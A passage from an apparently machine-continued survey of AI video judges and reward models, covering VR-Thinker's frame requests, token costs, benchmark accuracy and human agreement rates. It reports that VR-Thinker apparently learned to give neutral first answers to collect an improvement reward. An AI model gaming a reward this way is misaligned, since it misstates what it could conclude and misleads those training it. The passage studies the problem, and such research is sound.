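| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.8% | 53.6% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | 58.3% | 53.2% | 48.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.1% | 50.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o with alignment | 62.7% | 56.2% | 50.0% |

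No model did significantly better than chance on the hard actions. The models were from 2024, and newer ones are much better at related tasks, such as ordering two actions, so current models would probably score higher.

The alignment method in the last row finds matching moments before comparing them. A language model lists the stages of the action, such as bending the knees and reaching the lowest point. CLIP measures how well each frame matches the description of each stage. An algorithm then assigns every frame to a stage, choosing the best overall match that keeps the stages in order. GPT-4o compares only the frames relevant to the statement.

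Keeping the stages in order matters because different stages can look alike. A person halfway down in a squat looks much like a person halfway up, and only the position in the sequence tells them apart. On the easy actions, Burgess and colleagues measured how much each part of the alignment contributed:

| How the method chose frames | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| At random | 50.1% |
| Best match for each stage, in any order | 57.4% |
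| Best match with the stages in order | 62.7% |
| Times marked by people | 78.6% |

With random frames, GPT-4o did no better than guessing. Times marked by people raised the best automatic method's score by 16 points, so poor alignment caused a large share of the errors on easy actions. On hard actions, GPT-4o reached only 51.0% even with the marked times. Better timing can't solve the remaining problem there, which is seeing a small difference, such as the angle at which a diver enters the water.

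The method also assumes that both people go through the same stages in the same order. That is reasonable for a squat but not for building a Minecraft house, where forcing two recordings into one sequence could match unrelated moments.

### A correct preference for the wrong reason

In the harder version of the test, models had to find the differences themselves. On easy actions, Gemini 1.5 Pro failed to mention 66% of the annotated differences and GPT-4o failed to mention 30%, although Gemini was better at matching a given difference to the right video. A model can recognise a difference when asked about it and still not mention it unprompted. A judge asked only which recording is better isn't told which differences to look for.

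Preference accuracy can make a judge look more observant than it is. Suppose a judge is always right when it sees the decisive difference and guesses when it doesn't. If it sees the difference in a share k of the pairs, its accuracy is

k + (1 − k)/2

If a judge guesses at random whenever it misses the decisive difference between two recordings, an accuracy of 70%, typical of Gemini's labels in PLARE, would mean that it saw the difference in only 40% of pairs. Robometer's accuracy of 82.5% would mean that it saw the difference in 65%. The true shares could be lower, because a judge can also be right for an unrelated reason. GPT-4V almost always preferred a careful household attempt to a careless one, but when both attempts were good, it also described flaws that did not exist.

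A correct label helps the reward model whatever the judge's reason for it, but a judge that relies on an incomplete reason can fail as the agent improves. Suppose a judge looks only at whether the drawer is open at the end. Early in training this gives good labels, because most bad attempts leave the drawer shut. Later, every attempt opens the drawer, and the attempts differ in whether the robot pulled gently or nearly broke the handle. The judge's accuracy on the early recordings doesn't predict its accuracy on these.

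Burgess and colleagues did not ask which performance was better, so their results don't show how often models reach a correct preference for the wrong reason. To test this, researchers could take pairs of recordings with a single known difference and replace the moment where they differ in the worse recording with the matching moment from the better one. A model that had relied on that difference should then call the recordings equal.

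## A reward model that goes back for the frames it skipped

Most model judges receive all their frames at the start, so software has to drop most of a long recording before the judge sees any of it. A judge can instead start with a few frames and request others when it needs them.

### The cost of showing everything

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VR-Thinker*, put the cost of one frame at about 500 visual tokens, more than the 200 assumed in earlier examples. At that price, the ten-minute Minecraft recording costs:

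| Frames shown | Tokens for one recording | Tokens for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| All 12,000 | 6,000,000 | 12,000,000 |
| One per second (600) | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| Four | 2,000 | 4,000 |

Even at one frame per second, a single recording exceeds Qwen3-VL's context window of about 256,000 tokens.

Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *WorldReasonBench*, measured similar costs. Their benchmark tests whether AI video generators can continue a scene correctly from a starting image, and Qwen3.5-27B answers questions about the results. The last two columns below extend their figures for a five-second video:

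| Frames per second | Tokens for five seconds | Tokens per frame | Tokens for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,500 | 450 | 540,000 |
| 4 | 9,000 | 450 | 1,080,000 |
| 8 | 12,200 | 305 | 1,464,000 |

Each frame used fewer tokens at eight frames per second, probably because software shrank the frames to stay within a limit. The extra tokens used at higher frame rates helped little. When Qwen3.5-27B compared two videos directly, it agreed with people 73.1% of the time with about ten frames per video and 72.3% of the time at four frames per second.

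Using the same number of frames for every video limits computation but can distort comparisons between videos of different lengths. In one WorldReasonBench test, a model judge received eight frames from each video. It ranked the eight-second and twelve-second versions of OpenAI's Sora 2 first and second among 11 generators, whereas people ranked them fifth and sixth. Wu and colleagues suggest that eight frames from a longer video show more events, which the judge wrongly scored as better content. Those frames are also further apart, so they show less of how smooth the motion is.

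### How VR-Thinker requests frames

VR-Thinker is a reward model for AI-generated video, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It compares two videos made from the same text prompt:

1. Software takes four evenly spaced frames from each video. The model receives these eight frames, the prompt and the total number of frames, so it has the information that most of the footage is missing.
2. The model writes a short record of what the frames show, called a snapshot, and reasons about which video is better.
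3. If it can't decide yet, it gives a provisional answer with a confidence level from 1 (high) to 3 (low), and requests more frames by number.
4. Software adds those frames to the context, and the model writes a new snapshot and reasons again.
5. After a set number of rounds, software removes the requested frames. The snapshots and the reasoning stay.
6. The final answer names the better video, or a tie, on four points: match with the prompt, visual quality, motion quality and overall preference.

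In one example, the prompt was for a video of a girl walking forward. The first video showed her, but the four frames from the second showed only an empty street. The model provisionally chose the first video, but with low confidence because the girl might have appeared in the skipped frames. It requested eight more frames, still found no girl in the second video, and confirmed its choice.

### Why the context stops growing

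Wang and colleagues estimate the total number of tokens in the context as

total ≈ (N₀ + p · N₁) · V

Here N₀ is the number of initial frames, N₁ is the number of frames per request, p is the number of rounds for which requested frames stay in the context, and V is the number of tokens per frame. The total number of rounds doesn't appear in the formula because each new batch of frames replaces an old one. With eight initial frames, eight per request, p = 1 and 500 tokens per frame, the total is (8 + 8) × 500 = 8,000 tokens, whether the model makes two requests or twenty. If every frame stayed in the context, twenty requests would bring the total to 84,000.

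The paper's more detailed version of the formula keeps one extra batch, which would make the total 12,000. The paper's memory measurements fit the smaller figure better. VR-Thinker used 7.1 gigabytes of GPU memory for its context, while UnifiedReward-Think, an earlier reward model, used 4.1 gigabytes with 8 frames and 16.1 with 32. At the same memory per frame, VR-Thinker held about 14 frames at a time.

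The formula leaves out the text, which does accumulate, at up to 400 tokens per round. This hardly matters over a few rounds, but Wang and colleagues write that the method in principle has no upper limit on frames. Going through all 12,000 frames of the Minecraft recording in batches of eight would take 1,500 rounds and could produce 600,000 tokens of text, more than twice Qwen3-VL's context window. Looking at one frame per second of two such recordings is more realistic, and would take 150 rounds and up to 60,000 tokens.

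Extra rounds also take time, even if the context stays small. On one GPU, VR-Thinker took 7.6 seconds per judgement, compared with 5.4 seconds for UnifiedReward-Think with 8 frames and 10.3 seconds with 32.

### Training a model to look again

The starting model could not reliably request frames in the right format, so Wang and colleagues first trained it on 1,200 worked examples written by GPT-4o. They then had the model judge many pairs and trained it further on only those of its answers that were right on all four points. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning.

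In this last stage, half of the accuracy reward depended on the overall preference and half on the three separate criteria. A judge that guesses at random between two videos and a tie is right a third of the time, and training then reinforces whatever faulty reasoning came before the guess. Four such answers have 3⁴ = 81 combinations, so guessing all of them correctly is much rarer. The advantage must be smaller than this suggests, because a video that looks better often moves better too, so one lucky guess can make several answers right.

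A further reward encouraged the model to improve its answer from round to round. It was 0.2 times the sum of the changes in accuracy between rounds. The intermediate answers cancel in that sum, which leaves

accuracy reward + improvement reward = 1.2 · (final accuracy) − 0.2 · (first accuracy)

A model whose final answer is completely right therefore earns 1.0 if its first answer was also completely right, but 1.2 if its first answer was completely wrong. Wang and colleagues suspect that when the weight was larger than 0.2, the model learned to give neutral first answers, leaving room for improvement. A weight of 0.2 reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it, so the first answers may not reflect what the model could have concluded from the first eight frames.

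The model also needed an incentive to keep requesting frames. Many pairs are easy to judge without the extra frames, and a badly formatted request loses reward, so reinforcement learning can teach a model to stop requesting them. When fewer than 20% of the model's sampled answers to a question included a request, those answers received a bonus.

### Results on short and longer videos

Wang and colleagues compared VR-Thinker with earlier reward models on three sets of human preferences. UnifiedReward gives its verdict without extended reasoning, and UnifiedReward-Think reasons at length in text but can't request frames. The table shows how often each model chose the video that people preferred, leaving out ties:

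| Test | Videos | UnifiedReward | UnifiedReward-Think | VR-Thinker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenAI-Bench | All | 76.8% | 80.4% | 82.3% |
| GenAI-Bench | Longest tenth | 71.6% | 76.4% | 81.4% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | All | 78.6% | 79.1% | 80.5% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | Longest tenth | 72.2% | 76.7% | 79.6% |
| MJ-Bench-Video | All | 69.5% | 71.9% | 75.6% |
| MJ-Bench-Video | Longest tenth | 67.3% | 69.6% | 74.8% |

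VR-Thinker lost less than one point on the longest videos, while UnifiedReward-Think lost two to four. This is the expected result if requesting frames makes up for sparse sampling.

Showing more frames from the start also narrows the gap. With 32 frames instead of 8, UnifiedReward-Think scored 81.0%, 79.8% and 72.5% on the three full tests, which reduced VR-Thinker's lead on VideoGen-RewardBench to 0.7 points. With 256 frames, its score fell on two tests. The two models also had different training data, so the requests for frames don't account for all of the remaining lead. A 32-frame comparison on the longest videos would be more informative, but the paper gives these results only for the full tests.

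Li, He and colleagues (2026) found in *IsoVRBench* that knowing which two generators made the videos is enough to predict 74.1% of the preferences in GenAI-Bench. A judge can therefore score well without watching carefully, by recognising the typical look of a better generator. This makes VR-Thinker's 82.3% less impressive than it would be against a baseline of 50%.

The videos in VideoGen-RewardBench range from about 49 to 173 frames, so even the "long" ones are short compared with the Minecraft recording, which has 69 times as many frames as the longest of them. When Wang and colleagues doubled the number of frames in the videos, VR-Thinker's accuracy fell by less than one point. But they did this by duplicating existing frames, which added no new events for the model to find.

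*Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) trained a reward model on screen recordings of agents using a computer. The model was 84.7% accurate at judging whether the agent had succeeded, compared with 75.0% for GPT-5.2. But it judged one recording at a time, so these results don't show whether VR-Thinker's method of comparing two videos would work on long episodes.

### Chosen frames and random frames

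To check whether the model's choice of frames mattered, Wang and colleagues ignored its requests and returned random frames from the same videos. Accuracy dropped clearly. This suggests that the model had learned to request useful frames, but the mismatch between requested and returned frames could also have caused errors. A model that requests frames 24 to 36 and receives others may describe them as if they were the ones it requested.

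Shao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking With Tools, Not With Pixels*, tested a more radical change on still images. Models that "think with images" can ask software to crop or enlarge part of a picture. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that received the enlarged picture and another that received only a note saying the image had been skipped. The version that received only the note scored 1.4 points higher on average across six tests. They conclude that the useful part is the written request, in which the model states where to look and what to look for.

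There are two reasons to doubt that the same is true of VR-Thinker. The model in the still-image study had already received the whole picture, so a crop showed little that was new, whereas VR-Thinker can request frames showing events that were in none of its first eight. Looking again also brought no overall benefit in that study. The original model, answering directly without tools, averaged 73.9% on the six tests, compared with 69.8% for the version with returned pictures and 71.2% for the version without. Training a version of VR-Thinker on requests that return no frames would show how much the frames contribute and whether it could skip fetching them.

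The still-image study also shows why VR-Thinker needed a bonus for making requests. Without one, the version that received pictures had stopped using its tools by step 300 of reinforcement learning.

### Events that give the judge no reason to look

In the example of the girl, the model had a reason to search because the prompt described something missing from the first frames. An unexpected event may leave no such clue. In the earlier example of two equally good Minecraft houses, the zombie's blow would probably fall between two of the initial frames, which are 150 seconds apart. All eight frames would then show normal building work, and the instruction to build a house doesn't mention zombies. The model would have no reason to request more frames, and it could confidently call the recordings equal.

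Even a model that did search would need many requests to cover a long video. The half-second blow lasts ten frames, so sampling one frame in every ten is guaranteed to catch it. A 173-frame video requires 18 frames, or three requests of eight frames each, while the ten-minute recording requires 1,200 frames, or 150 requests. The method works best when something in the first frames narrows the search, such as a health bar that is lower in one frame than in the one before.

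VR-Thinker can also search too much, which Wang and colleagues call "overly cautious" reasoning. This happens mainly when only one video matches the prompt or when the two videos are almost identical, and it wastes time but rarely changes the answer. The extra search for the girl was one of their examples. *AdaTooler-V* (2025) addresses unnecessary requests by estimating how much a tool improves the answer to each training question and adjusting the reward for using the tool to match. That could teach a judge which kinds of recording are worth a second look, but the judge would still have to use the frames it already has to decide whether to look again.

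Snapshots, like other written notes, can leave out details, which the model can then recover only by requesting the frames again. In one of the examples that Wang and colleagues used to show GPT-4o the right format, the model receives eight new frames, but its second snapshot repeats the first word for word. The only trace of the new frames is a general remark in the reasoning that the motion is smooth.

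### Losing track of the frames while reasoning

A model can also make little use of frames that are still in its context. When it generates a word, a mechanism called attention gives each earlier token a weight that determines how much that token contributes. As the model writes more, its own text can take up a growing share of the total weight, leaving less for the video.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Hurts*, measured this by giving Qwen2.5-VL 128 frames from each video and asking it questions about them. They identified the frame that received the most attention when the model gave its answer, and found that attention to that frame declined steadily throughout the reasoning. When they inserted a second copy of the frame next to the original, attention still declined but stayed much higher.

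On 300 questions, repeating the four most helpful frames raised accuracy from 62.7% to 65.0%, a gain of about seven questions. The researchers found those frames by measuring how much each one raised the probability of the correct answer. That method requires the correct answer, which a judge doesn't have, so they trained a small network to predict which frames to repeat. They report that it improved results for both Qwen2.5-VL and the newer Qwen3-VL.

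*Remember-R1* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related pattern in reasoning about still images, where attention to the image fell further when the answer was wrong than when it was right. The loss of attention may not have caused the errors, since hard questions could lead to both. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, sustained attention to the image, and reasoning that kept mentioning visible details. The resulting models scored higher than Qwen2.5-VL models of the same size on all seven tests, although rewarding correct answers probably accounts for some of the improvement.

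VR-Thinker's requests for more frames may help for the same reason that repeating frames does, since the new frames appear close to the reasoning that uses them. But each round also adds text between the first eight frames and the final answer.

Reasoning in writing still seems worthwhile for judging generated videos. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Think, then Score* that reward models that reasoned first predicted preferences more accurately than models that scored directly. Training was unstable when the score was generated in the same text as the reasoning, so they separated the two. Training with the Bradley-Terry loss was much smoother.

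### How far people agree about generated videos

No judge can match human preferences perfectly if people disagree with each other. In *Boosting Text-to-Video Generative Model with MLLMs Feedback* (2024), Wu, Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4V matched human judgements 69.65% of the time when choosing which generated video better fitted its prompt. They called it a reliable annotator because qualified human annotators agree with each other about 70% of the time. That figure came from earlier studies of text and images, so it doesn't show how often people agree about video.

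Nor is 70% the highest score a judge could get. Suppose one video in each pair really is better, and each person identifies it with probability q, making mistakes independently of other people. Two people then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 70% when q is about 0.82. A judge that always picked the better video would match one person's label 82% of the time, because the person is wrong the other 18%. GPT-4V's 69.65% would mean it picked the better video about 81% of the time, nearly as often as a person. If the labels came from a majority vote of five such people, a perfect judge would match them 95% of the time.

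*MSBench* (2026) measured agreement on generated videos directly. Excluding ties, annotators agreed with each other 77.0% of the time, while the benchmark's automatic score matched people's choices 67.1% of the time. The gap is about ten points, but the human figure comes from only 74 comparisons between annotators and has a standard error of about five points.

Agreement also depends on the question. In *SoliReward* (2025), five annotators agreed 54.7% of the time when comparing two videos and 77.3% when giving a yes-or-no label to one video. Chance explains part of this difference, since guesses match more often when there are fewer possible answers. After correction for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the figures were 0.35 for comparisons and 0.49 for single videos. Christiano and colleagues found the opposite with game and robot clips, although a yes-or-no label is simpler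 than a numerical score. In *VideoJudge* (2025), people comparing two text answers about a video agreed 94.8% of the time.

Collecting more labels per pair will reveal the better video when people disagree because they make mistakes, but it only shows which taste is more common when they disagree because they want different things. In *MSBench*, ratings were least consistent for visual appeal, where personal taste matters most.

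Researchers can also make a judge look more accurate by removing the pairs that people disagree about. *VGI-Bench* (2026) dropped every pair its two annotators disagreed on before testing its model judge. Under the assumptions above, dropping such pairs would raise GPT-4V's score from 70% to 78% without improving the model. The real effect is probably larger, because people tend to disagree about the hardest pairs. In WorldReasonBench, a model judge was right 89.1% of the time when people's ratings of the two videos differed by more than 1.5 points out of 5, but only 47.5% of the time when they differed by 0.5 or less.

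Reward models make some errors even where people agree. For *IsoVRBench*, Li and colleagues cut generated videos into six pieces and shuffled the pieces. People preferred the original's motion in all 45 pairs they judged. The best of nine reward models, VideoReward, picked the original 60.8% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so 58.9% of the time. Giving the models more frames raised the best score only to 66.1%. Fetching skipped frames would not help models like these, because a person can tell that the order is wrong from the frames the models already have.
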